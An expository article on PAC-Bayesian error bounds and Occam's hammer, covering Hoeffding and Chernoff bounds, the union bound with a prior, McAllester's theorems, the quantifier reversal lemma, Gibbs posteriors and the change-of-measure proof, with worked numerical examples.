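# PAC-Bayesian Error Bounds and Occam's Hammer

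## Training error, true error and the union bound with a prior

A classifier is a rule that assigns labels to inputs. A learning algorithm usually picks one because it makes few mistakes on a set of labelled examples, so the classifier's error rate on those examples tends to understate its error rate on new ones. An error bound, or generalisation bound, is a theorem that limits this gap. PAC-Bayesian bounds apply to procedures that return a probability distribution over classifiers instead of a single classifier. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term that Alquier's *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) credits to Valiant. "Bayes" refers to the two distributions involved, a prior fixed before the data arrive and a posterior chosen afterwards, though neither has to come from Bayesian statistics. Blanchard and Fleuret's *Occam's hammer* (2007) derives closely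 related guarantees by combining error bounds that already hold for individual classifiers. Both approaches extend the union bound with a prior, an older argument that covers a learner choosing from a countable list of classifiers.

Throughout, a sample S consists of n labelled examples drawn independently from one unknown distribution (i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"). The true error R(h) of a classifier h is the probability that h mislabels a new example from that distribution. Its training error R̂(h) is the fraction of the examples in S that h mislabels. R(h) is unknown, but R̂(h) can be computed from the data. A bound therefore gives a computable upper limit on R(h) that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, where δ is the accepted failure probability.

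Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, points out that independent sampling from one distribution is the only assumption here that nobody can verify. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. No bound of this kind covers its use on Twitter.

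### One classifier, fixed in advance

Suppose someone settles on h before seeing S. Each example then behaves like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "mistake" with probability R(h), so the number of mistakes follows a binomial distribution. The simplest consequence is Hoeffding's bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The proof uses Markov's inequality, which states that a nonnegative random quantity exceeds c with probability at most its mean divided by c. By Hoeffding's lemma, exp(tn[R(h) − R̂(h)]) has mean at most exp(nt²/8) for any t > 0. Markov's inequality then implies that the gap R(h) − R̂(h) exceeds s with probability at most exp(nt²/8 − nts). Choosing t = 4s makes this bound exp(−2ns²), and setting it equal to δ and solving for s gives the formula.

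Hoeffding's lemma treats every coin as if it were as noisy as a fair one, which is wasteful when mistakes are rare. Chernoff's bound avoids the waste. It compares training and true error through the KL divergence between two coin flips,

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is zero when q = p and grows as p moves away from q. If the true error is p, the probability of k or fewer mistakes is at most e^(λk) · (p e^(−λ) + 1 − p)^n for every λ > 0, again by Markov. For k/n below p, the best λ turns this into exp(−n kl(k/n‖p)). Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ,

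kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) ≤ ln(1/δ) / n,

where the left side counts as zero if the training error is above the true error.

This inequality bounds R(h) only implicitly. The explicit bound is the largest p for which kl(R̂(h)‖p) is at most ln(1/δ)/n. It has no closed formula, but kl(q‖p) increases as p goes from q to 1, so a binary search finds it. For example, suppose there are n = 1000 examples, the training error is 5% (50 mistakes) and δ = 0.05. The limit on the divergence is then ln(20)/1000 ≈ 0.0030. At p = 0.08 the divergence is 0.0070, which is too high, and at p = 0.06 it is 0.0009, which is below the limit. At p = 0.07 it is 0.0034, still slightly too high. The search converges to 0.0687, so the true error is at most about 6.9%. Hoeffding's bound on the same data gives 8.9%.

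The kl bound can never be the looser of the two, because kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)² (Pinsker's inequality), and substituting this lower estimate gives back Hoeffding exactly. A sharper estimate in Seldin's textbook shows where the gain comes from:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( 2R̂(h) ln(1/δ) / n ) + 2 ln(1/δ) / n.

As the training error approaches zero, the square-root term vanishes and the remaining term shrinks like 1/n. With no mistakes in 1000 examples, inverting the kl inequality gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the true error, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 3.9%.

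One can also compute the bound directly from the binomial distribution, without approximations. Langford defines the binomial tail inversion as the largest p for which k or fewer mistakes in n examples still have probability at least δ. In the running example it gives 6.3%. For a single fixed classifier this bound essentially can't be improved, because if the true error is large enough, it fails in exactly a fraction δ of samples. It also gives a sensible result after zero mistakes, when the textbook method of adding two standard deviations produces an interval of width zero.

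In all three cases, R(h) is fixed and the sample varies. The 95% therefore describes how often the bound holds across samples, not the probability that R(h) lies below 6.9% given the sample at hand.

### Why the bound fails after selection

If the algorithm looks at S first and returns the classifier with the lowest training error, the same formula no longer gives a valid 95% bound for that classifier. The 95% held for each classifier separately, and choosing the lowest training error favours classifiers whose training error on S happens to be below their true error.

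Suppose 1000 classifiers all have a true error of 8% and make mistakes independently of one another. The kl bound drops below 8%, and so fails, for any classifier that makes 59 mistakes or fewer. For a given classifier this happens about 0.7% of the time, well within the permitted 5%. Among 1000 classifiers, though, it typically happens to six or seven, and the chance that it happens to at least one exceeds 99%. The algorithm returns the classifier with the fewest mistakes, so the bound for that classifier fails just as often.

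Seldin gives a more extreme example. A learner tries to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or odd day. There are 2n students, and the learner sees n of them. Its list contains every possible mapping from IDs to "even" and "odd", so some mapping fits the sample perfectly and the training error is zero. The learner can only guess for the students it has not seen, who make up at least half of the total, so the true error is at least a quarter.

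One remedy is to hold out some examples and test the chosen classifier on them. This works because the classifier was chosen without using those examples, but it leaves fewer for training. The alternative is a bound that holds even when the classifier is chosen using the same examples that measure its training error.

### The union bound with a prior

Seldin describes δ as a budget for things going wrong. A single classifier can spend all of it. With a countable list, one divides the budget up in advance: choose numbers π(h) ≥ 0 that add up to at most 1 over the list, and let h's own bound fail with probability at most δπ(h). The result, also known as the Occam's razor bound, is that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, every classifier h on the list satisfies

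kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) ≤ ( ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

The proof is short.

1. Fix h. Because π(h) does not depend on the sample, Chernoff's bound applies with δπ(h) in place of δ, and the inequality fails for this h with probability at most δπ(h).
2. The probability that it fails for at least one h is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. This is the union bound, and it needs no assumption about how the classifiers' mistakes are related.
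3. That sum is δ times the total of the π(h), so it is at most δ.

If this failure event does not occur, the inequality holds for every classifier in the list simultaneously, so it holds for the one the algorithm picks, regardless of the selection rule. Step 1 could use any other bound for single classifiers instead of the Chernoff bound.

The numbers π(h) are called a prior, but they need not have anything to do with belief, as van Erven (2014) notes in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*. A badly chosen prior gives a loose but still valid bound. Adjusting π after seeing S breaks the proof, because step 1 then no longer applies.

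For 1000 classifiers under a uniform prior, the budget in the running example grows from ln(20)/1000 to ln(20,000)/1000 ≈ 0.0099, and inverting the kl bound gives 8.7%. The other two bounds take the same substitution:

| Bound on the true error (n = 1000, 50 mistakes, δ = 0.05) | One classifier fixed in advance | One picked from 1000, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| Chernoff, kl form | 6.9% | 8.7% |
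| Binomial tail inversion | 6.3% | 8.2% |

In the lower two rows, having a thousand times as many classifiers to choose from raises the bound by less than two percentage points, because the bound depends on their number only through its logarithm. Non-uniform priors can handle infinite lists. If a code fixed beforehand describes every classifier, one can set π(h) = 2^−(length of h's description in bits), and each extra bit then adds ln 2 to the numerator. Shorter descriptions therefore get tighter bounds, which is a form of Occam's razor. Seldin does something similar for binary decision trees, giving a tree of depth d the weight 2^−(d+1) · 2^−(2^d). With the running example's 5% training error, the bound is 9.0% for a tree of depth 3 and 15.2% for one of depth 6.

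Although the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of predictors, it can still be too large to be useful. Alquier considers a small neural network on 100 × 100 pixel images, with 100 hidden units and weights restricted to +1 or −1, which gives 2^1,000,100 possible networks. With 10,000 examples and no training mistakes, the uniform-prior Hoeffding bound is about 5.9 (Alquier prints 13.58, but the formula as given yields 5.9), while an error rate cannot exceed 1. With a million examples the bound would fall to 0.59, still above the 0.5 error rate expected from tossing a coin.

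This looseness is partly inherent in the problem. Langford constructs, for any prior, a learning task in which some classifier violates the binomial version of the bound with probability at least δ − δ², which is 4.75% at δ = 0.05. Nobody can therefore improve the bound much without further information. However, his construction relies on classifiers whose mistakes are independent. If all the classifiers on the list were the same, the correct bound would be the one for a single classifier, but the union bound would still add a penalty for choosing among them. Real classes contain many near-duplicates, which is why the union bound is loose for them.

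### Continuous classes

Near-duplicates become unavoidable once classifiers have real-valued parameters. For example, if straight-line separators in the plane are indexed by the line's angle, a prior spread smoothly over the angles gives any single angle probability zero, so ln(1/π(h)) is infinite and the bound on R(h) is the trivial value 1. A prior can put positive weight on individual classifiers, but only on countably many, and every other classifier still has probability zero. Blanchard and Fleuret note that the razor is therefore essentially useful only for countable classes. Some bounds do cover uncountable classes, notably those of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, but they require a limit on how many different labellings the class can produce on a finite sample. For an arbitrary class with no known structure, the lecture slides *Statistical Machine Learning* describe a razor-like guarantee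 for any data-dependent choice as hopeless.

The same slides suggest a way around this problem, which is to let the algorithm choose a classifier at random. Each classifier's bound fails with probability at most δ, so if the algorithm ignores the data and draws h from the prior, the bound for h also fails with probability at most δ, however many classifiers there are. The algorithm could instead use the data to pick a set of classifiers, such as those with low training error, and draw h from the prior restricted to that set. If the set always has prior mass at least a, the restriction multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most 1/a. Using each classifier's bound at level aδ instead of δ cancels this factor, so the overall failure probability is again at most δ.

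The bound now uses the prior mass of a region of classifiers, which can be positive even when each single classifier has mass zero. A region with a thousandth of the prior mass contributes ln(1000) to the bound, the same as picking one classifier out of a thousand, so a classifier drawn from it with 5% training error gets the same 8.7% bound. Near-duplicate classifiers also no longer loosen the bound, since an algorithm with no reason to prefer one of them can draw at random from them all. For a general posterior, the region's mass is replaced by the density ratio θ(h), which is how much more likely the posterior is than the prior to pick h. The logarithm of θ(h), averaged over the posterior, is the KL divergence that appears in PAC-Bayesian bounds.

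### Three kinds of guarantee

Once the output is random, "the true error is at most such-and-such" can mean several things. With probability at least 1 − δ,

- over the draw of S, every classifier in the class satisfies its bound (a uniform guarantee, such as the union bound with a prior);
- over the draw of S, the mean true error under the posterior satisfies a bound (an averaged bound, the usual PAC-Bayesian kind);
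- over the draw of S and of one classifier h from the posterior, that h satisfies its bound (a single-draw bound, also called pointwise or disintegrated).

Uniform guarantees are the strongest, but according to *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density* (2020) they tend to be crude for modern algorithms, because they depend on the whole class and not on what the algorithm does with it. Of the two weaker kinds, the same paper matches averaged bounds to systems that draw a new classifier every time they run, and single-draw bounds to systems that draw once and keep the result, which is closer to ordinary practice. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (2024) counts Blanchard and Fleuret's paper among the sources of single-draw bounds.

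An averaged bound does not guarantee that the particular classifier drawn has low error. A posterior with a mean true error of 8% could put 90% of its weight on classifiers with 3.3% error and the rest on classifiers with 50% error. A single-draw bound applies to the drawn classifier, but its δ combines the probability of an unlucky sample with that of an unlucky draw. Blanchard and Fleuret separate the two with Markov's inequality. If the joint failure probability is at most 0.0025, then on at least 95% of samples, no more than 5% of the posterior's weight is on classifiers whose bound fails. This loosens the bound by raising a term in its numerator from ln(20) ≈ 3.0 to ln(400) ≈ 6.0.

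Averaged bounds typically hold for all posteriors simultaneously, so one can compute the bound for several and keep the best, but Alquier's single-draw theorem holds only for one rule, fixed in advance, that turns samples into posteriors. *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* (2022) ranks single-draw bounds as the hardest to obtain, though with a fixed prior the extra effort is slight, and Alquier derives both kinds from one inequality in a few lines. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) also lists a weaker kind, the bound in expectation, which averages over samples too. It has no confidence level, so it gives no guarantee for the particular sample someone has collected.

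## McAllester's original theorems, 1998 to 2003

The argument about regions of classifiers works only if the algorithm commits in advance to a minimum prior mass a for the region it will pick. David McAllester, then at AT&T Labs, removed that condition in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1998) by proving an averaged bound that holds for all regions simultaneously, whatever their mass. By 2003 he had extended the bound to arbitrary posteriors.

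McAllester wanted to combine the advantages of Bayesian and PAC guarantees. A Bayesian can put knowledge of the problem into a prior, but the usual Bayesian guarantees assume that the prior is true. PAC guarantees assume only i.i.d. data, but for classifiers with real-valued parameters they mostly relied on Vapnik and Chervonenkis's limits on the number of ways a class can label a sample. These limits depend on the class's VC dimension and leave no room for prior knowledge. *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1999, the journal version) presents its results as an alternative to the VC dimension that allows an informative prior and still holds for every i.i.d. data distribution.

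John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson had come close to this in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (1997). With colleagues they had developed "luckiness" bounds, which get tighter when the data happen to suit the classifier. In *A PAC-Bayesian Margin Bound for Linear Classifiers*, Herbrich and Graepel quote Shawe-Taylor and Williamson's 1997 concession that a Bayesian might call luckiness "just a complicated way of encoding a prior". Later accounts divide the credit differently. Guedj (2019) writes that McAllester introduced PAC-Bayesian inequalities, building on Shawe-Taylor and Williamson's remarks, while *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) attributes the first such bounds to Shawe-Taylor and colleagues, and the name and several extensions to McAllester.

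### Sets of classifiers that fit the data

Fix a prior π on any class of classifiers, countable or not, and write π(U) for the prior mass of a set U. The learner picks U after seeing the sample and draws a classifier from the prior restricted to U. Let R(U) and R̂(U) be the mean true error and mean training error of such a draw. Suppose first that U contains only consistent classifiers, meaning classifiers that make no mistakes on S. In Herbrich and Graepel's restatement, McAllester's 1998 theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over S, every such U with positive prior mass satisfies

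R(U) ≤ ( ln(1/π(U)) + ln(1/δ) + 2 ln n + 1 ) / n.

Herbrich, Graepel and Williamson (2004), in *The Structure of Version Space*, give the same constants for the set of all consistent classifiers.

With 1000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a set with a thousandth of the prior mass, the bound is 2.5%. The union bound with a uniform prior gives 1.0% for a consistent classifier picked from a list of 1000. Most of the difference comes from the 2 ln n term, which contributes 13.8 of the 24.7 in the numerator. The looser bound works on continuous classes and holds for all sets simultaneously.

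The theorem bounds only the average true error over U, but Herbrich and colleagues use Markov's inequality to show that at least half of U's members have a true error below twice the bound. For linear classifiers, Herbrich and Graepel used the averaged bound to derive a guarantee for one particular classifier. A linear classifier corresponds to a direction, or a point on a sphere. If it separates the sample with room to spare (a large margin), then all directions within a certain angle of it also fit the sample, and they form a cap whose mass under a uniform prior has a formula. The majority vote of the cap always agrees with the direction at its centre. When that vote is wrong, at least half of the cap is wrong, so the central classifier's true error is at most twice the mean over the cap. The resulting bound grows with the logarithm of the inverse margin, whereas the best earlier margin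 bound grew with the square of the inverse margin.

### The quantifier reversal lemma

The 1998 proofs start with a bound that, for each classifier separately, holds with high probability over the data. The goal is to show that, with high probability over the data, the bound holds for most classifiers together, with "most" measured by the prior.

Markov's inequality is enough for a single confidence level fixed before the data arrive. Suppose each classifier's level-α bound fails on at most a fraction α of samples. Then the prior mass of the classifiers whose bounds fail has mean at most α over samples, so it exceeds α/δ with probability at most δ. With α = εδ, the level-εδ bound therefore holds for all but a fraction ε of the prior mass, with probability at least 1 − δ. But the learner needs the failing classifiers to have small prior mass compared with U, whose mass depends on the data,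 so ε cannot be fixed in advance. The lemma must cover every ε at once, which requires a bound for each classifier at every level α.

It assumes that h's level-α bound fails with probability at most α, for every h and every α, and that a bound which holds at one level also holds at all smaller levels. Hoeffding's and Chernoff's bounds both behave this way. Fix a number b between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over S, the following holds for every ε > 0: all but a fraction ε of the prior mass lies on classifiers whose own bounds hold at level

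(εbδ)^(1/(1−b)).

The proof applies Markov's inequality twice.

1. Let p(h) be the highest level at which h's bound holds on the sample at hand. The level-α bound fails only when p(h) is below α, so this happens with probability at most α. Statisticians call such a quantity a p-value.
2. A number u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 falls below α with probability exactly α, so p(h) is at least as large as u in distribution. The mean of u^(−(1−b)) is 1/b. Hence p(h)^(−(1−b)) has mean at most 1/b over samples.
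3. This is true of every h, so it remains true after averaging over the prior. The prior average of p(h)^(−(1−b)) depends only on S, and its mean over samples is at most 1/b. By Markov, with probability at least 1 − δ it is at most 1/(bδ).
4. On any such sample, apply Markov to the draw of h from the prior. The quantity p(h)^(−(1−b)) reaches 1/(εbδ) for at most a fraction ε of the prior mass. For all other classifiers p(h) is above (εbδ)^(1/(1−b)), so their bounds hold at that level.

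Since ε enters only in step 4, after the event in step 3 has occurred, the conclusion holds for all ε simultaneously. The level εδ suffices for a single ε, whereas the lemma's level also includes the factor b and the exponent. With b = 1/n, this adds roughly ln n to the numerator of the bound. Occam's hammer, nine years later, starts from the same kind of family.

### From the lemma to the theorems on sets

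An appendix by Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, shows the lemma at work. A classifier makes no mistakes on n examples with probability (1 − R(h))^n. The level-α statement for h is therefore "if h is consistent, then −ln(1 − R(h)) is below ln(1/α)/n", and it fails with probability at most α. Put this family into the lemma with b = 1/n, and set ε = γπ(U) for a set U of consistent classifiers. The classifiers that violate the statement have total prior mass at most γπ(U), so they make up at most a fraction γ of U. Hence, except with probability γ over the draw of h from U,

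−ln(1 − R(h)) < ( ln(1/π(U)) + ln(1/γ) + ln(1/δ) + ln n ) / (n − 1).

This bound already applies to a single drawn classifier, with separate failure probabilities for the sample and for the draw. Valle-Pérez and Louis state it for the set of all consistent classifiers.

An averaged bound follows by treating γ as variable. The amount by which (n − 1) · (−ln(1 − R(h))) exceeds ln(1/π(U)) + ln(1/δ) + ln n is larger than t with probability at most e^(−t), so its mean over U is at most 1. Since R(h) ≤ −ln(1 − R(h)), the mean true error over U is at most

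( ln(1/π(U)) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 1 ) / (n − 1).

With three or more training examples, this bound implies the 1998 formula whenever that formula is below 1. In the numerical example, it gives 1.8%, while the 1998 formula gives 2.5%.

Nothing in the argument depends on zero training error except the family of statements that goes in. With Hoeffding's bound as the family, the same steps bound the mean *squared* gap between true and training error over U. The square of the mean gap is no larger, by Jensen's inequality, and so for every set U, whatever its training errors,

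R(U) ≤ R̂(U) + √( ( ln(1/π(U)) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 1 ) / (2(n − 1)) ).

McAllester's 1998 paper also has a theorem for the prior restricted to an arbitrary set. The lower-order constants here come from this derivation. For a set with 5% training error and a thousandth of the prior mass, the bound is 14.4%, compared with 12.0% from Hoeffding's bound and a union bound over 1000 classifiers.

### From sets to arbitrary posteriors

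Restricting the prior to a set leaves the relative weights within the set unchanged, but many useful procedures weight classifiers more finely. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) mentions language models for speech recognition, which blend predictions based on the last two words with predictions based on one word or none. Picking the single structure with the shortest description instead gives a much smaller model that performs badly. Another example in the paper is a weighted mixture of all the exponentially many prunings of a large decision tree.

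McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*, replaced the cost ln(1/π(U)) with the KL divergence between posterior and prior. Write R(ρ) and R̂(ρ) for the mean true and training errors under a posterior ρ. As Langford, Seeger and Megiddo, in *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers*, quote the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ over S every posterior ρ satisfies

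R(ρ) ≤ R̂(ρ) + √( ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2 ) / (2n − 1) ).

The 2003 paper has the same constants and allows any loss between 0 and 1 in place of the error rate.

The earlier results are special cases of the new theorem, up to small constants. If ρ is the prior restricted to U, the density ratio θ(h) equals 1/π(U) on U, so the KL divergence is ln(1/π(U)) and the example above gives 14.7%. If ρ puts all its weight on one classifier, the KL divergence is ln(1/π(h)), and the bound is close to the Hoeffding form of the union bound with a prior. McAllester notes that the new theorem can give a tighter bound than the union bound even on countable classes, when the posterior spreads over exponentially many classifiers with similar training errors. A posterior spread evenly over half of a uniformly weighted list has a KL divergence of only ln 2, however long the list is.

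The proof changed more than the theorem between 1999 and 2003. McAllester's original argument bounded the posterior mean of the gap Δ(h) = |R(h) − R̂(h)| directly and then applied Jensen's inequality. Robert Schapire suggested bounding the mean of Δ(h)² instead, which gives a shorter proof. The 2003 proof begins by showing that, with probability at least 1 − δ over S, the prior average of exp((2n − 1)Δ(h)²) is at most 4n/δ. This is closely related to step 3 of the quantifier reversal lemma. For Hoeffding's bound, p(h) is exp(−2nΔ(h)²) whenever the true error is above the training error, so p(h)^(−(1−b)) equals exp((2n − 1)Δ(h)²) when b = 1/(2n).

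McAllester then solves a constrained maximisation problem to find how large the posterior mean of Δ(h)² can be if the prior average obeys its limit, instead of applying Markov's inequality to the draw of h. The maximum is (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(4n/δ)) / (2n − 1), and rounding ln 4 up to 2 gives the published constants. Modern proofs get the same result in a few lines by a change of measure. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) has ln(2n) where McAllester has ln n + 2.

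Despite its title, "PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging" (1999) gives a guarantee for drawing a classifier at random for each prediction, which McAllester calls stochastic model selection. Model averaging takes the weighted majority vote instead. Herbrich and Graepel's argument for the cap shows that the vote's true error is at most twice the mean true error. McAllester expected voting to do better than drawing, but in 2003 he still listed a better guarantee for it as an open problem. Langford and colleagues had made some progress with a bound based on the vote's margin. It counts the training examples that the vote gets wrong or gets right by less than a required margin, and adds a term that grows with the KL divergence and as the required margin shrinks.

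### The posterior that minimises the bound

The 2003 theorem holds for all posteriors at once, so a learner may look for the one with the lowest bound. The difficulty is that classifiers with lower training error tend to occupy less prior mass. Suppose a class contains three sets, each with the same training error throughout, and the learner restricts the prior to one of them:

| Training error in the set | Prior mass of the set | Bound on the mean true error (n = 1000, δ = 0.05) |
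|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1/10 | 16.4% |
| 5% | 1/1000 | 14.7% |
| 3% | 1/1,000,000,000 | 15.8% |

The middle set wins here. McAllester's second main theorem gives the best posterior of any shape, for a finite class. Abbreviate K = ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2, so that the quantity to minimise is

B(ρ) = Σ ρ(h)R̂(h) + √( (KL(ρ‖π) + K) / (2n − 1) ).

1. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to ρ(h) is ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) + 1, which tends to minus infinity as ρ(h) approaches zero. Moving a little weight onto a neglected classifier therefore always lowers B, and the best ρ gives positive weight to every classifier that has positive prior weight.
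2. At the minimum, shifting a little weight from one classifier to another leaves B unchanged to first order. The derivative of B with respect to ρ(h) must then be the same number μ for every h. Writing λ = 2√( (2n − 1)(KL(ρ‖π) + K) ), this condition is

   R̂(h) + ( ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) + 1 ) / λ = μ.
3. Solving for ρ(h) gives

   ρ(h) = π(h) · exp(−λR̂(h)) / Z,

   where Z makes the weights add up to 1.

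This is the Gibbs posterior, named after a distribution in statistical physics in which energy takes the place of training error and λ is an inverse temperature. At λ = 0 it equals the prior, and as λ grows it concentrates on the classifiers with the fewest training mistakes.

The formula for λ is implicit because it contains the KL divergence, which depends on λ. McAllester warns that several values of λ can satisfy the equation and that B can have several local minima. One can instead compute B for a range of λ and keep the λ that gives the lowest B. Online learning algorithms such as weighted majority use the same exponential weights, but McAllester notes that their guarantees require choosing the right λ before seeing the data.

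Suppose there are 1000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a Gibbs posterior whose KL divergence from the prior is ln(1000). Then λ is about 388, and each additional training mistake multiplies a classifier's weight by about 0.68. Herbrich and colleagues point out that when a fixed fraction η of the labels is wrong, Bayes' rule also multiplies the weight by a constant for each mistake, η/(1 − η). A factor of 0.68 corresponds to η ≈ 0.40. The posterior that minimises the bound is therefore the one a Bayesian would hold if they believed that 40% of the labels were wrong, even if the classifiers it favours disagree with only 5% of them. Part of this gap comes from Hoeffding's bound, which is loose when mistakes are rare.

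The 2003 theorem bounds only the mean error over the posterior. *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (2025) shows that, with high probability, the error of a single draw from a Gibbs posterior decreases as more prior mass falls on classifiers with similar or smaller training error.

McAllester also found that a much simpler posterior does nearly as well. Take the prior restricted to classifiers whose training loss lies between ℓ and ℓ + 1/n, and let q(ℓ) be the prior's density of training loss at ℓ. For a suitably chosen ℓ, the bound for this posterior is at most

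ℓ + 1/n + √( ( ln(1/q(ℓ)) + ln(1/δ) + 2 ln n + 2 ) / (2n − 1) ),

and no posterior, the Gibbs posterior included, can bring it below

ℓ + √( ( ln(1/q(ℓ)) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2 ) / (2n − 1) ).

With n = 1000, δ = 0.05 and q(ℓ) = 0.001, the two differ by about 1.7 percentage points, so a learner limited to the sets of the 1998 theorem would lose little. However, the result assumes that the loss on each example varies continuously with the classifier's parameters. The error rate doesn't satisfy this assumption because it counts each prediction as either right or wrong.

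## The change-of-measure proof, step by step

McAllester's 2003 proof bounds an average over the prior, then extends the bound to the posterior by solving an optimisation problem. Later proofs keep the first step but replace the optimisation with a short inequality that relates any posterior mean to a prior mean. The inequality doesn't involve samples or error rates, so it can be proved first.

E_ρ[f] is the mean of f(h) when h is drawn from the posterior ρ, E_π[f] is the same mean under the prior π, and E_S is a mean over samples.

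### The change-of-measure inequality

For any function f on the classifiers and any posterior ρ,

E_ρ[f] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[e^f].

Alquier credits the inequality for finite classes to Kullback and the general version to Donsker and Varadhan, after whom it is usually named. A posterior can raise the mean of f by moving weight to classifiers where f is large, and the inequality limits this increase for a given KL divergence. The proof uses the density ratio θ(h) = ρ(h)/π(h).

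1. Write f(h) as ln θ(h) + ln( e^(f(h)) / θ(h) ).
2. Average over ρ. The mean of ln θ(h) is KL(ρ‖π), by definition.
3. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the mean of the other term is at most ln E_ρ[e^f/θ].
4. Dividing by θ undoes the reweighting. Drawing from ρ and dividing by θ gives the same average as drawing from π, except that classifiers which ρ never picks drop out. Since e^f is positive, leaving them out can only lower the average, so E_ρ[e^f/θ] ≤ E_π[e^f].

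Jensen's inequality is exact when e^f/θ is the same for every classifier, which means θ is proportional to e^f. ρ is then the Gibbs distribution again, with f in place of minus λ times the training error. Alquier's proof shows that for every other ρ, the gap is the KL divergence from ρ to this Gibbs distribution. *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales* (2011) instead fixes ρ and chooses f = ln θ, which also gives equality. So nobody can improve the inequality in general while using only the KL divergence and the prior mean of e^f.

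### One use of Markov's inequality

Now let f depend on the sample as well, so that f(h, S) measures how far h's training error on S is from its true error. For each sample, define

M(S) = E_π[ e^(f(h, S)) ].

1. Hold S fixed. By the change-of-measure inequality, every posterior ρ satisfies E_ρ[f(h, S)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln M(S). Nothing is random in this step.
2. Take the mean of M(S) over samples. It is an average over samples of an average over classifiers. The prior is the same for every sample and e^f is positive, so the two averages can be taken in either order: E_S[M(S)] = E_π[ E_S[e^(f(h, S))] ]. The inner mean now concerns one fixed classifier.
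3. M(S) is nonnegative, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ.

Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ over S, every posterior ρ satisfies

E_ρ[f(h, S)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ln E_π[ E_S[e^(f(h, S))] ].

The result covers all posteriors at once because M(S) doesn't depend on ρ. A sample is good if M(S) is below its limit and bad otherwise, regardless of which posterior is chosen. On a good sample, step 1 gives the bound for every ρ, including one picked by trying thousands and keeping the best. The union bound instead has a separate bad event for each classifier.

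Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, reaches the same conclusion by fixing a rule that maps samples to posteriors and applying Markov's inequality to that rule. The rule is arbitrary, so it can be one that picks a posterior violating the bound whenever such a posterior exists. Even this rule picks a posterior that violates the bound with probability at most δ, so the bound holds for all posteriors simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

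The price depends on what the learner actually did with the data. Seldin compares bounds based on the VC dimension to an all-you-can-eat buffet, where customers pay at the entrance, and PAC-Bayesian bounds to a restaurant where they pay on the way out for the dishes they took. For a countable class he also splits the bill into two parts:

KL(ρ‖π) = E_ρ[ln(1/π(h))] − H(ρ),

where H(ρ) is the entropy of the posterior, a measure of how widely it spreads. The first part is the average cost under the union bound with a prior, and the entropy is a discount for not choosing more finely than necessary. Take a uniform prior over 10,000 classifiers. A posterior on a single one of them has a KL divergence of ln(10,000) ≈ 9.2. Spreading it evenly over ten classifiers earns a discount of ln(10) ≈ 2.3 and brings the divergence down to 6.9.

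A usable bound requires an f that gives information about the errors and whose exponential mean, E_S[e^f], has a known upper bound for each classifier. The best-known PAC-Bayesian bounds differ mainly in their choice of f.

### The Seeger–Maurer bound

Take f(h, S) = n · kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)). The mean of e^f over samples can be written out exactly. A classifier with true error R makes k mistakes with probability C(n, k) · R^k (1 − R)^(n−k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of n. When it does, e^f equals

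(k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k) / ( R^k (1 − R)^(n−k) ).

In the product the powers of R cancel, which leaves

E_S[e^f] = Σ C(n, k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k), summed over k from 0 to n.

So the mean is the same for every classifier whose true error is strictly between 0 and 1. It is a sum over k from 0 to n, where each term is the probability of getting exactly k heads in n tosses of a coin with bias k/n. No term exceeds 1, so the sum is at most n + 1. Maurer used Stirling's formula for factorials to lower this bound to 2√n for n ≥ 8, and Seldin notes that a direct calculation covers smaller n. Maurer also proved that the sum is at least √n. For n = 1000, the sum is about 40 and the upper bound 2√n is about 63.

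The theorem now limits the posterior mean of kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)). Because kl is convex in its two arguments together, Jensen's inequality shows that the kl between the mean errors is no larger than the mean kl. With probability at least 1 − δ over S, every posterior therefore satisfies

kl(R̂(ρ)‖R(ρ)) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

Seeger and Langford proved a first version, and Maurer supplied the constant. Earlier statements had ln(2n) instead of ln(2√n) and n − 1 instead of n. According to Maurer, with 10,000 examples, a bound that used to hold with a failure probability of 1 in 100 now holds with a failure probability of less than 1 in 10,000.

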